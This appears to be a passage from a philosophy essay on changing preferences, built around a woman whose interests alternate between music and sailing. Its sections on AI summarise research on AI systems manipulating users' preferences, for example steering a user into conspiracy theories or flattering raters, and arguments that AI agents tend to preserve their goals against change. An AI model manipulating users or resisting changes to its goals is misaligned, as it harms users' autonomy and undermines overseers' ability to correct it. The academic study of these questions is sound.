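Bagchi criticises Dori Kimel's defence of promising. Kimel argues that promises needn't be too burdensome, because people can attach conditions to them, and those who accept promises should often release the person who made them if things turn out badly. Bagchi replies that someone who doesn't expect to change her mind won't attach a condition. If she promises to help unless she decides it isn't worth the trouble, she has hardly promised anything. People also have less reason to release someone when only her values have changed.

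Mara can make better use of conditional promises than most people, because she knows her history and doesn't choose when her interest in music ends. A promise to play if she is in a music phase is therefore a real promise, much like a promise to play unless she is ill. The neighbour could accept it and find a backup pianist. If she promised unconditionally and hid her history, she would mislead him about how much he could rely on her.

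If she did promise unconditionally, after telling him about her shifts, there is a strong case for holding her to it. He trusted her and hired nobody else, and his daughter will be disappointed if there is no music. Mara can still play well, and none of this depends on whether she wants to. Bagchi accepts that harm, trust and reliance give people reasons to keep promises, and thinks promises also have some force of their own because being able to bind oneself is valuable.

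That ability is especially valuable to Mara. Other people can't count on her interest in music to last, so they have to rely on her promises. If every change in her interests cancelled those promises, she could hardly arrange a duet for next month, even on a day when she cared only about music.

Bagchi's conclusion is mainly about the law. People can avoid making promises if they dislike being bound, but they can hardly live without contracts. So she thinks courts should enforce contracts to protect other people's interests, not to make people stay true to their earlier values. American contract law already leaves some room for changes of mind. Someone who breaks a contract usually has to pay compensation but doesn't have to do what they agreed to do, and the other party can't recover losses he could reasonably have avoided. If the neighbour had agreed to pay Mara $300 and had to pay another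 pianist $400, she would typically owe him the extra $100.

Morally, she may owe him more than that, particularly if he wanted a friend to play. On a value-based theory, the harm and broken trust give her a reason to play in June whatever her interests are. On the simplest desire theory, she has a reason only if keeping the promise serves something she wants at the time, such as not hurting her neighbour. Most people in her position would have such a desire, and a shift from music to sailing wouldn't remove it.

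Bagchi assumes that the person who makes a promise is the same person who has to keep it. If Mara were a series of agents, one might object that the agent who now wants to sail never promised anything. But even Millgram thinks there is a person who outlasts each of these agents. The neighbour accepted a promise from that person, who can still keep it.

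## Choosing between options when the standard of choice changes

Mara can pay for only one course, and until now her only options have been piano and sailing. Suppose a gym offers a third course at the same price. She never loves the gym, but in every phase she thinks it fairly worthwhile. These illustrative scores show how much each course is worth to her, judged by the interests she has in each kind of phase:

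| Course | In music phases | In sailing phases |
|---|---|---|
| Piano | 10 | 0 |
| Sailing | 0 | 10 |
| Gym | 6 | 6 |

If Mara consults only her present interests, she never chooses the gym, because on any given day another course scores 10.

She could instead add up the scores over time, which is one form of temporal neutrality. Let *p* be the share of her life that she spends in music phases. The piano course then has a total of 10*p*, the sailing course 10(1 − *p*), and the gym course 6*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6. The gym beats the piano when *p* is below 0.6 and beats sailing when *p* is above 0.4, so it comes first only if her life is split fairly evenly between the two kinds of phase. If music phases took up 70 per cent of her life, the piano would come first with a total of 7, compared with 6 for the gym.

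A more protective rule is to pick the course whose lowest score is highest. That is always the gym, whose lowest score is 6, while the others' is 0. But this rule ignores how long each phase lasts. If Mara cared about sailing for three or four days a year and about music the rest of the time, the rule would still favor the gym, which seems to give those few days too much influence. She could compromise by adding up the square roots of the scores, which gives extra weight to low ones. The piano's total is then about 3.16*p* and the gym's about 2.45, and the gym comes out ahead of both alternatives when *p* is between about 0.23 and 0.77. Tossing a coin between piano and sailing, which Brink allows when two ideals are equally valuable, would give each phase an expected score of only 5.

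Under all of these rules except the one about present interests, Mara should make the same choice on Friday as on Saturday, as long as her estimate of *p* stays the same. So she can have lasting reasons even on a theory that bases reasons on desires, provided the theory counts the desires of all her phases.

### Comparing scores across phases

The calculations assume that a score of 10 means the same in both kinds of phase. Mara's choices within a phase can't establish this. On a sailing day, her choices could show that she ranks sailing first and the piano last, with the gym six-tenths of the way from the piano to sailing. But scores of 20, 12 and 0 would represent those preferences just as well as 10, 6 and 0.

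But doubling the sailing-phase scores changes the time-weighted result, even though Mara's preferences in each phase stay the same. If *p* is 0.5, sailing now totals 10, the gym 9 and the piano 5, so she should take the sailing course.

The worst-off rule still favours the gym after the doubling, but it has a similar problem. It switches to the piano if we add 10 to every sailing-phase score, because the lowest score is then 10 for the piano, 6 for the gym and 0 for sailing. The time-weighted ranking doesn't change, because every course gains the same amount. The time-weighted sum therefore depends on comparing the size of gains and losses in different phases, while the worst-off rule depends on comparing how well off she is in each.

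Mara may be able to make such comparisons more easily than two strangers could, because so much about her stays the same. If an evening with friends matters to her equally in every phase, she could ask how many evenings she would give up for each course. But if sailing absorbs her more than music does, an evening with friends may matter less to her in a sailing phase, and this method would overstate the sailing course's value. She could instead give her favourite course 10 and her least favourite 0 in each phase, as in the table, but that treats a lukewarm interest as if it mattered as much as a consuming one.

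### Giving one phase authority

Economists face a similar problem when they try to measure the welfare of someone whose preferences reverse. They often model her as a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer, and side with the planner. In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) examine several rules for deciding which of a person's temporal selves has authority, and argue that all of them are arbitrary.

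Under the present rule, the current self decides, so Mara alternates between piano and sailing. Under the priority rule, her earliest preference decides, so her choice depends on which phase came first. If the preference that most of her selves share decides, she chooses the piano when *p* is above 0.5 and sailing when it is below. She never chooses the gym, even when it has the highest total. Another approach gives authority to whichever selves are fully rational, but Mara reasons equally well in both kinds of phase.

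Mitrouchev and Buonomo think adding up well-being over time would eventually lead back to the same arbitrary rules. They recommend asking first what makes someone the same person over time. If the answer is a psychological relation, it would make sense to base authority on psychological features too. This approach is unlikely to help Mara, because her phases belong to one person on almost every theory of identity, and they have the same memory and abilities.

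### Pettigrew's weighted average

In his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide as if she were a group of successive selves. Whichever self has to make the decision should use a weighted average of the utilities that all the selves give to each outcome:

*U*(*o*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*o*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*o*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*o*)

Here *u*₁(*o*) is how much one self values outcome *o*, and *w*₁ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. She then uses this weighted average to value outcomes and chooses the act with the highest expected value.

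*Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post about the book, derives limits on the weights from something like a moral duty to one's other selves. Future selves must get some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may have a claim if they made sacrifices that put the person where she is now. If Mara saved the money for the course by working extra shifts on music days, those earlier selves would have a claim on how she spends it. These limits don't settle the exact weights. Pettigrew elsewhere lists open questions, such as whether the deciding self should count for more than the others.

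The answer makes a large difference to Mara. Suppose half of her other selves care about music and half about sailing. Let *w* be the weight of her present self, with the rest spread evenly over the others. On a music day, the total weight on music is *w* + (1 − *w*)/2 = (1 + *w*)/2. The piano beats the gym if this is above 0.6, which means *w* is above 0.2. So if her present self gets more than a fifth of the weight, she will choose the piano on music days and sailing on sailing days. If it gets less, she will choose the gym on both.

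She could also base the weights on psychological connectedness. In the earlier illustrative figures, a music phase has a connectedness of 0.975 with another music phase and 0.65 with a sailing phase. If she spends equal time in each, music gets 0.975/1.625 = 0.6 of the total weight on a music day, and the piano and the gym tie.

As with the weights for connectedness, Mara's own view of these weights may change with her interests. Asking which interests she would prefer to have may not avoid this problem because, as Pettigrew points out, such second-order preferences often change together with the preferences they are about. Someone who prefers a life without children may be glad to have that preference, and after adopting a child he may be just as glad to have become a devoted parent.

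Parfit's objection about contemptible values applies here too, since the young Russian nobleman would have to give some weight to the values of the landowner he despises. A defender of the average could make that weight very small because the landowner's values are worse, but then the average, like Brink's view, depends on some values being better than others.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know how much they would value a transformative experience, such as becoming a parent, until they have had it. If so, an agent may not know her future self's utilities when she has to decide. This objection hardly applies to Mara, who knows from experience what both of her interests are like, but it would apply to someone whose next interest was always new.

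A simple desire theorist will ask why Mara's present self should use the average. Pettigrew's comparison with duties to other people gives an answer, but it won't persuade someone who thinks those duties also depend on what a person wants.

Mara could avoid averaging by making a plan on a music day and keeping to it. This is roughly what decision theorists call resolute choice, which requires someone to adopt the plan she most prefers at the start and then follow it exactly. Pettigrew objects that if she could plan her whole life at once, resolute choice would make it irrational for her ever to form new preferences and act on them. A less demanding rule would bind her only to a plan that she considers best at every time. But Mara has no plan that she considers best in both kinds of phase.

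### An agreement between phases

Another way to reach a single decision is Bruckner's hypothetical agreement between representatives of a person's phases, but what they would agree to depends on what they know.

Suppose Mara's music phases and sailing phases each have a representative who knows which phases she represents. If the two fail to agree, Mara buys nothing and both get 0. The gym gives each of them 6, while a coin toss between piano and sailing gives each an expected 5, so both should prefer the gym. Under the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, the best option is the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains. This is also the gym, with a product of 36, compared with 25 for the coin toss and 0 for either piano or sailing alone.

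The result changes if the representatives don't know which phases they represent. Suppose each thinks she is equally likely to represent any day of Mara's life. If she wants the highest expected score, she will favour the time-weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi similarly argued that people who didn't know their own position would choose to maximise average utility. John Rawls thought such people should make the worst outcome as good as possible. A representative who shared his caution would choose the gym whatever the value of *p*.

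So the contract still requires us to choose between adding up the scores and protecting the worst-off phase. We make that choice when we describe what the representatives know and how willing they are to take risks.

A critic could object that Mara never made such an agreement and that an imaginary contract binds nobody. Bruckner can reply that the contract is a way of finding out which principles are fair to every phase of her life, and doesn't depend on her consent. This reply works only if Mara has reason to be fair to her other phases, and the simplest desire theory implies that she doesn't.

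### When the choice changes the standard

Mara's shifts happen whichever course she takes. In other cases, what someone chooses affects what she will want. Krister Bykvist's *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?* (2010) gives an example in which you know that you will prefer to be single if you get married, and to be married if you stay single.

Bykvist argues that we face a contradiction if we hold both that a person's desires determine what is good for her and that she must prefer what is better for her. We can reconstruct the argument as follows:

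1. Your desires determine which of two lives is better for you.
2. If one life is better for you than another, you must prefer it, whichever of them you are leading.
3. Which life is better for you doesn't depend on which one you actually lead.
4. If you marry, you will prefer the single life, and if you stay single, you will prefer the married life.

Premise 1 implies that your preferences while married make the single life better, and your preferences while single make the married life better. Premise 3 then implies that each life is better than the other, which is impossible. Ignoring one set of preferences doesn't solve the problem, because premise 2 requires you to prefer the better life even while you are living it, and you always prefer the life you aren't living. The two lives can't be equally good either, because then you shouldn't prefer either of them.

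Bykvist's way out is to count only how you feel about a life while you are leading it. Suppose that these numbers represent your attitudes:

| | Attitude to married life | Attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| While married | 5 | 6 |
| While single | 9 | 8 |

You would rate the married life 5 while leading it and the single life 8 while leading it, so the single life is better for you. The 6 and the 9 don't count, because they are ratings of a life you aren't leading. This removes the contradiction by giving up premise 2, since the single life is better for you even though you would rank the married life higher while single.

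This means that someone can spend years wishing she were married even though staying single was better for her. Some people will find that odd, but she would have been less satisfied with her life if she had married. The solution depends on comparing the 5 with the 8, so it needs the same comparisons across changing standards as the time-weighted sum does.

Bykvist's view doesn't settle which course Mara should take. If she took the piano course, she would be very glad of it on music days and indifferent to it on sailing days. Even if only these attitudes count, she still needs a way to combine them.

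### Preferences that are easy to satisfy

If what counts is how someone feels about her life while she is leading it, she might do well just by changing what she wants. Suppose Mara could take a pill that removed her interest in both music and sailing and left her wanting only to count to ten over and over. She would satisfy that desire all day, every day. Most people would refuse the pill, even though it would beat every course in the table if this counted as a score of 10 at every moment.

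A desire theorist can answer that desires give us reasons to satisfy them, not to acquire them so that we can satisfy them. Similarly, a person who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but she has no reason to make more promises just so that she can keep them. Mara's reasons to take the pill therefore have to come from the interests she already has, and neither music nor sailing gives her any reason to want to count. The problem with this answer is that it also implies that an interest she lacks can't give her a reason to acquire it. If she could easily come to love opera, the satisfaction she would get from it seems to be at least some reason to try.

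Parfit discusses a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons*, in which someone offers to make you an addict and supply you with the drug for life. The drug gives no pleasure, but you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for it, which you can satisfy at once. If we add up satisfied desires, the addiction makes your life go better, which seems wrong. Parfit instead looks at your preferences about whole parts of your life, or about your life as a whole, and most people would prefer not to become addicts.

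The pill might change those preferences too. Afterwards, Mara might say that a life of counting was the best life she could have. To reject the pill, she has to rely either on the preferences she has before taking it or on some standard that doesn't depend on what she wants.

*In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Bruckner 2009) argues that many preferences people have adapted to their circumstances are rational, and uses the agent's own appraisal to distinguish them from those that aren't. If Mara lost the use of a hand and gradually came to prefer singing to playing the piano, she could reasonably endorse the change. But if the change also altered how she appraises her preferences, her endorsement would be weaker evidence that the change was good.

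The same difficulty arises when someone else causes the change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend "nudges", which influence what people choose without removing any options. They suggest judging a nudge by whether the person is happy about it once she knows how it worked. Pettigrew describes a man who doesn't want to adopt a child until his government secretly manipulates him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child and is glad when he learns what happened. The manipulation passes the test, although it seems plainly wrong. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew looks for a better test using his weighted average, which can count the man's earlier values as well as his later ones.

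### AI systems that influence what people want

Developers usually train AI systems to satisfy human preferences as if those preferences never changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when preferences do change and when the system can influence them.

Carroll and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making. At each step, the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state. A reward function scores each step, and the system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. They add the person's "cognitive state", *θ*, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the steps, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function,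 *R*_θ. The system's action can affect the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state.

The same step may therefore score high when evaluated from one cognitive state and low when evaluated from another. If no policy is optimal by every reward function the person could come to have, the situation is called normatively ambiguous. Someone then has to choose which evaluations count.

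In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At first, he scores being shown them at −100, but once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100 each time. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original state. Suppose each step counts at the score Bob gives it at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories then adds up to 0 over two steps and 100 over three, and the total keeps growing. By this standard, a system that plans at least three steps ahead should always turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start.

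Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet. An assistant that always used his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score it −10 at every step. The example adapts a case Parfit gave about his own youthful ambition.

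They compare eight standards that a designer might use:

| Standard | Which evaluations count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's evaluation of each step at the time | Rewards changing Bob so that he is easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The evaluation she has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it rewards manipulation even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The evaluation she has at the start | Entrenches her early preferences, and can make Derek miserable |
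| Natural shifts reward | The evaluations she would probably have had without the system | Can't help her improve on those evaluations, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her evaluation at the time, but the system must not alter how her preferences develop | Often leaves the system with little or nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Her evaluation of the next step only | Can still reward harmful influence, and makes the system less capable |
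| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designer treats as correct | Someone has to choose it, and acting on it may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluation she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The authors propose ParetoUD, under which a policy passes only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could have. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. For Bob, the only such policy is to do nothing.

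Several of these standards resemble existing methods. Recommender systems built to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, since each click shows what the user wants at that moment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles final reward and may help explain why chatbots flatter people, since flattery can make someone rate an answer more highly.

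Making a system plan less far ahead can prevent some kinds of influence but not others. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases with two reward functions, in which the system can cause a permanent change from one to the other. They prove that if the change would raise the long-run average real-time reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause it. But planning less far ahead can encourage clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose the headline, while one that plans further ahead can take the lost trust into account.

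Suppose Mara would naturally spend half her time in each phase, and an assistant buys her course for her. If the assistant can't affect her shifts, the real-time standard gives the same result as the time-weighted sum, so the assistant buys the gym course and scores 6 a day on average. If it could end her sailing phases, it could buy the piano course and score 10. The real-time standard therefore rewards the assistant for removing one of her interests. The natural shifts standard doesn't, because sailing keeps half the weight whatever the assistant does to her.

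ParetoUD gives Mara less guidance than one might expect, and its result depends heavily on what happens if the assistant does nothing. If buying nothing scores 0 in both kinds of phase, all three courses pass and none is at least as good as another in both, so the standard doesn't rank them. If keeping the money would be worth 1 to her in every phase, only the gym passes, because each of the other courses scores 0 in one kind of phase.

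Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction can be hard to define in practice. They also assume that the system knows all the person's possible reward functions and how they change, although a real system would have to learn this. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even with full information. The model also has no direct way to express a person's wish not to be influenced, which can appear only through the scores she gives to steps. If Mara objected to losing her interest in sailing, it would be more natural to let her evaluate the change itself.

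They also point out that changing the story can change our view of a case without changing the mathematics. If Bob were influenced by an education he resisted at first and later valued, rather than by conspiracy theories, the influence could seem good. So the model can't always show which preferences should count. They think designers will have to either be very cautious or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable, but are still fairly optimistic, because people often manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose preferences change.

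A later paper, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), extends the problem from a single user to a whole population. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changes in the environment, differences between people, and the pattern of their social connections. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interacting with AI systems, so a system helps produce the signals it is supposed to follow. It also warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent her longer-term commitments. A snapshot of Mara on a music day, for example, would leave out sailing. A year's record would include both interests, but the assistant would still need a rule for weighing them.

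## Value drift and reasons to preserve one's present values

Value drift is change over time in an agent's basic values or aims. So far Mara has been unable to prevent hers. Suppose that on a music day someone offers her a free pill that would make her present interests permanent. It has no side effects, but it is irreversible, and she would never care about sailing again. There is only one pill. Does she have a reason to take it?

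Whether the pill would help her depends on what she wants. If she wants to play only for as long as she cares about music, losing interest would not frustrate that desire, and the pill would do nothing to satisfy it. If she wants to become a fine pianist whatever she comes to care about, her sailing phases get in the way and the pill would help.

Suppose that without the pill she would spend half her days in music phases and half in sailing phases, and that she always does what she cares about at the time. A day of playing scores 10 and a day of sailing 0 by the interests she has in music phases, and the scores are reversed in sailing phases. Judged by her interests on Friday, her days will average 5 without the pill and 10 with it. Judged by her interests on each day, they will average 10 either way. So the pill is worth a great deal to her if she judges the future by her present interests,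 and nothing if she judges each day by the interests she will have then.

### Three ways to lose an interest

Mara might abandon her interest in music on purpose, for instance by taking a different pill that destroyed it. She might let it go by turning down the pill that would preserve it, even though she knows a shift is coming. Or a shift might surprise her, as her first one presumably did.

If someone who cares about music chooses to give up that interest or let it lapse, we can ask whether her choice was rational by the standards she had when she made it. An unforeseen shift in her interests involves no choice. It may be bad luck, but it isn't a mistake unless she ignored some warning.

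Mara can foresee her later shifts, though she can't predict their dates. At the earlier rate of roughly one shift every ten days, a music phase has only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting another thirty days. Only the pill lets her do anything about this, so once she has it, MacIntosh's rules about rational change would require her to take it on a music day.

### Shemmer's argument that desires support themselves

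In *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, Shemmer (2013) argues that any desire that gives someone a reason to act also gives her a reason to keep that desire. On the desire theory he has in mind, a desire gives a reason only if the person wants the thing for its own sake, knows the relevant facts, and endorses the desire after deliberation. He relies on Bratman's account of policies to explain endorsement.

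He starts from an objection to desire theories that he finds in the work of Parfit and the philosopher Jonathan Dancy:

- **A.** A desire can't give someone a reason to keep that very desire.
- **B.** A desire that gives no reason to keep it gives no reason to pursue its object.
- **C.** So no desire gives anyone a reason to pursue its object.

Shemmer accepts B but rejects A. His defence of B, applied to Mara, runs as follows:

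1. Suppose that Mara's desire to play gives her a reason to practise but that she has no reason to keep the desire. Nothing else counts for or against practising, or for losing the desire.
2. Then it would not be irrational for her to will the desire away, if she could.
3. If the desire went, her reason to practise would go with it.
4. So she could rationally will away a reason that she knows she has.
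5. But willing away a known reason is irrational, other things being equal.
6. So she must have a reason to keep the desire.

If nothing else supplies that reason, the desire itself must do so.

Premise 5 is open to doubt. A woman who asks a friend to release her from a promise is trying to get rid of a reason, and she need not be irrational. Shemmer can say that other things are not equal in her case, because keeping the promise would be a burden. If it were no burden, her request would be strange but not clearly irrational, since once her friend agreed, she would not have failed to do anything.

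One could also resist the argument by saying that Mara's desire gives her a reason only to avoid the combination of wanting to play and not treating that desire as a reason to practise. She could avoid this combination by losing the desire, so she would have no reason to keep it. Shemmer replies that she would then have no reason to practise either. Most desire theorists want to say that she does have such a reason.

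A third objection concerns arbitrary choices. A teacher decides to use Mill's defence of free speech to show a class how to analyse an argument, although several other texts would do equally well. He seems to have a reason to go ahead with Mill but no reason to keep preferring Mill. Shemmer answers that the teacher's reason is pragmatic and comes from the time it would take to reconsider, not from his desire to use Mill.

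Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, discuss three general pragmatic benefits of stable goals: people use their mental resources more efficiently, protect what they are doing from interference, and stay motivated when there is no immediate reward. Mara could gain all three by taking the pill. But she would gain them equally by taking it on a sailing day, so they give her a reason to have some steady interest and no reason to prefer music.

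Parfit argues that desires can't support themselves. If they could, a fully informed desire to be in pain later would give someone a reason to go on wanting the pain, which he thinks is clearly false. Shemmer replies that most people have a policy of disregarding passing desires that would cause them discomfort, so a desire for future pain gives them no reasons at all. Someone who did endorse the desire would have a reason to keep it, but Shemmer doubts that other people's intuitions tell us much about such an unusual person. This reply won't satisfy anyone who thinks that agony gives everybody a reason to avoid it, but they already had grounds to reject the theory that reasons come from desires, whatever it implies about keeping them.

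### Two phases and one pill

If Shemmer is right, Mara's desire for music gives her a reason on a music day to keep that desire, and only the pill will reliably preserve it. On a sailing day, her desire to sail gives her an equally good reason to make that desire permanent. So in each phase she has a reason to prevent the other from returning, and whether she spends the rest of her life wanting music or sailing may depend on which day she gets the pill.

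On a music day, she has a reason to suppress her interest in sailing only because, in her case, it drives out her interest in music. If a different pill would let her keep both interests, Shemmer's argument would support taking that one instead.

Shemmer distinguishes keeping a desire from acquiring one, because otherwise people would have reasons to acquire countless desires that they lack. On his view, Mara would have a reason to keep her interest in sailing if she had it, but on a music day she does not. She therefore has no reason that day to protect her future sailing phases unless some present desire favours them.

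Shemmer compares endorsing a desire to admitting a new member to a community. The new member gets a vote and will presumably use it to stay. Mara is more like a community whose two members never attend the same meeting, so either could vote to expel the other. A community can prevent this with a rule that applies at every meeting, and Mara could similarly adopt, in both phases, a policy of treating both interests as worth keeping. Taking the pill would then conflict with a policy she endorses. Shemmer accepts that the reason a desire gives for keeping it can be outweighed.

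Without such a policy, she has reason to take or destroy the pill before her interests switch. On a music day, she values permanent music at 10 a day, alternation at 5 and permanent sailing at 0. Suppose she leaves the pill in a cupboard, with a 50% chance that she will take it in a sailing phase and a 50% chance that she will never take it. Leaving it there is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, while destroying it is worth 5 and taking it is worth 10. On a sailing day, the figures are the same with the two interests swapped. If representatives of her music and sailing phases had to agree in advance, a cautious pair would destroy the pill, because each would then be sure of 5.

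Shemmer's argument also doesn't directly cover the pill, because it is about willing a desire away, and Mara would only be failing to protect a desire if she turned the pill down. Someone who has a reason to keep a letter shouldn't throw it on the fire, and they probably also have some reason to stop it from blowing in. How much they should do to save it depends on what they would have to give up. The pill is free, but by taking it Mara would give up all her future sailing, which is a serious loss if she cares about her life as a whole.

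### Gallow on desires chosen at random

Shemmer asks what an agent has reason to do, whereas some writers on artificial intelligence try to predict what a rational agent would do when its goals are unknown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would tend to protect those goals from change, because an agent whose goals have changed is less likely to achieve the old ones. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a stronger version, in which an agent that cares only about maximising a certain utility function will never do anything it expects to alter that function.

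An agent can sometimes achieve its present goal better by letting that goal change. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent called Sia who has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button will make her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one will make her want only to press the left one again. If she starts with the left button, she loses her goal at once, but she will press the left button five times in ten presses. If she protects her goal by pressing nothing, she will never press the left button.

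Gallow then asks whether Sia is at least more likely than not to keep her desires if we know nothing about what they are. He represents her desires by a function *D*, which gives each possible outcome a number that is higher the better the outcome satisfies her. He treats these numbers as random and makes three assumptions about them:

- Every outcome has the same expected score.
- A score is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.
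- Learning the score of one outcome tells us nothing about the score of another.

On these assumptions, if Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. A bias appears when she first chooses whether to keep her desires and then makes another choice.

In Gallow's example, Sia first keeps or changes her desires and then chooses between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires, she will choose *a*. If she keeps them, she will choose whichever prize she now prefers. So she should change them only if:

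*D*(change and get *a*) > max{*D*(keep and get *a*), *D*(keep and get *b*)}

Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. If we also assume that all the scores have the same distribution and that ties have zero probability, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to have the highest score. She keeps her desires in two of them, so the chance that she keeps them is two-thirds. With *n* prizes, the chance is *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 91 per cent for ten prizes.

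Sia tends to keep her present desires because she will then make the later choice by the standard she has now. The model allows her to like having new desires just as much, so this bias doesn't come from attachment to the old ones. If she could bind herself in advance to choose a particular prize, she could get either prize with either set of desires, and on the same assumptions the odds of her keeping her desires would return to even. Mara can bind herself only in part, because she can pay for the piano course in advance but can't make herself concentrate during the lessons.

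Gallow claims only that keeping one's desires is more likely than changing them in a great many decisions, because he doesn't estimate how often agents face choices like the one about prizes and how often they face choices like the one about buttons. He also grants for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires would be like a random draw, although he thinks training a system for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task.

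An online critic objected that Gallow's models were too simple, because his one-off choices don't let an agent put itself in a better position for later. Gallow replied that he was trying to prove things about every decision rather than a particular one, and that he began with easy cases before turning to sequences of choices. This reply is less effective for desire preservation than for his other results, because he works through only one small example of desire preservation. He expects the same mechanism to operate in many other cases but doesn't prove that it does.

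We know what Mara wants, so we don't need the odds. If on Friday she cares only about which course she will eventually take, and a shift would make her choose sailing, she does better by taking the pill. But this assumes that she should judge both futures by the interests she has on Friday.

### The timing problem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that this kind of rationality doesn't require an agent to keep her goals. They distinguish it from the kind that consists in choosing one's ends for good reasons. We can reconstruct their argument as follows:

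1. An agent is instrumentally irrational only if she fails to take a required means to a goal she has.
2. As long as she still has a goal, she has not yet failed to take a required means to it by abandoning it.
3. Once she has abandoned it, it is no longer her goal, so she can't fail to take a required means to a goal she has.
4. So she is never instrumentally irrational just because she abandons a goal.

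They don't claim that agents will in fact abandon their goals, or that keeping a goal is useless for achieving it.

To test the argument, suppose that Mara's goal on Friday is to give a recital in June, whatever she cares about by then. A doctor tells her that without the pill she will be in a sailing phase in June, and she knows she would then refuse to play. Taking the pill is therefore a necessary means to giving the recital. *Instrumental Mythology* (Schroeder 2005) sets out the principle, central to most philosophical discussions of the subject, that an agent has a reason to do any act that is a necessary means to an end she has. Philosophers dispute this principle, and Joseph Raz denies that there are instrumental reasons of this kind. If the principle is true, however, Mara has a reason on Friday to take the pill.

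If she refuses the pill on Friday, she fails to take a necessary means to a goal she has that day. This seems to make premise 2 false, at least if the premise covers letting a goal lapse as well as abandoning it. The recital won't fall through until June, but she makes the mistake on Friday. Similarly, if she refused to order a score she needed for the recital, she would be irrational when she refused, not on the night of the concert.

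Southan, Ward and Semler consider this objection and agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure that she will later lack the means to achieve her goal. But they make an exception when she will lack the goal itself, because she will then never fail to achieve a goal she still has.

The exception is hard to justify in this way. Suppose a father wants his children to inherit his house, knows that they will inherit it only if he signs a will, and refuses to sign. His plan fails after he dies, when he no longer has any goals. So he too never fails to achieve a goal he has at the time, but his refusal is clearly irrational. He is irrational because he doesn't take the necessary means to his end while he has that end, and the same is true of Mara.

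Interpreting the requirement differently gives a better defence. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* argues that a person must either intend the necessary means to her end or not intend the end. If Mara decides on Friday not to give the recital after all, she meets this requirement without taking the pill. So on this view the timing argument reaches the right conclusion about an agent who abandons a goal. It doesn't excuse Mara if she turns down the pill while still intending to give the recital, because she then violates the requirement from her refusal until she gives up that intention.

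An intention is easier to give up than an interest. Mara could cancel the recital and still care about music as much as before. She would then be coherent, but might still have reasons to give the recital and to protect the interest that supports it. To decide whether she does, we have to return to Shemmer's argument.

Someone sympathetic to the timing problem could point out that a conditional goal doesn't commit an agent to wanting it achieved after she has lost it, but a goal like Parfit's wish to save Venice does. An agent who judges the whole future by her present goals usually has a reason to keep them, because keeping them is a means to achieving them. An agent who judges each day by the goals she will have that day lacks this reason, but she may have a reason to adopt goals that are very easy to achieve. These two ways of judging resemble the initial and real-time standards that Carroll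 and colleagues compare. The idea of taking suitable means to one's ends doesn't determine which of them an agent should use.

### Whether drift is a loss

On the simplest desire theory, Mara's shift from music to sailing is a loss by the interests she has on Friday and a gain by those she has on Saturday. The theory has no further standard that could show either judgment to be mistaken.

On a value-based theory, Mara's shift between music and sailing is neither a loss nor a gain, provided that sailing is as worthwhile as music. If she suddenly stopped caring whether she hurt other people, that would be a loss, even though she wouldn't mind it. She would have a strong reason to take a pill that prevented such a change. Her reasons to take a pill that prevented her interest in sailing depend on more ordinary facts. Without sailing to interrupt her, she might become a much better pianist, but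 she would also lose one of the two things she most enjoys.

Nagel's claim that reasons are timeless gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to take a pill that would end her sailing phases. On his view, she should provide now for whatever she will have reason to do later, but that depends partly on whether she takes the pill. If she takes it, she will have no sailing phases to provide for. Nagel could say that the sailing she would give up is worth having in itself, but he would then be relying on the value of sailing as well as the timelessness of reasons.

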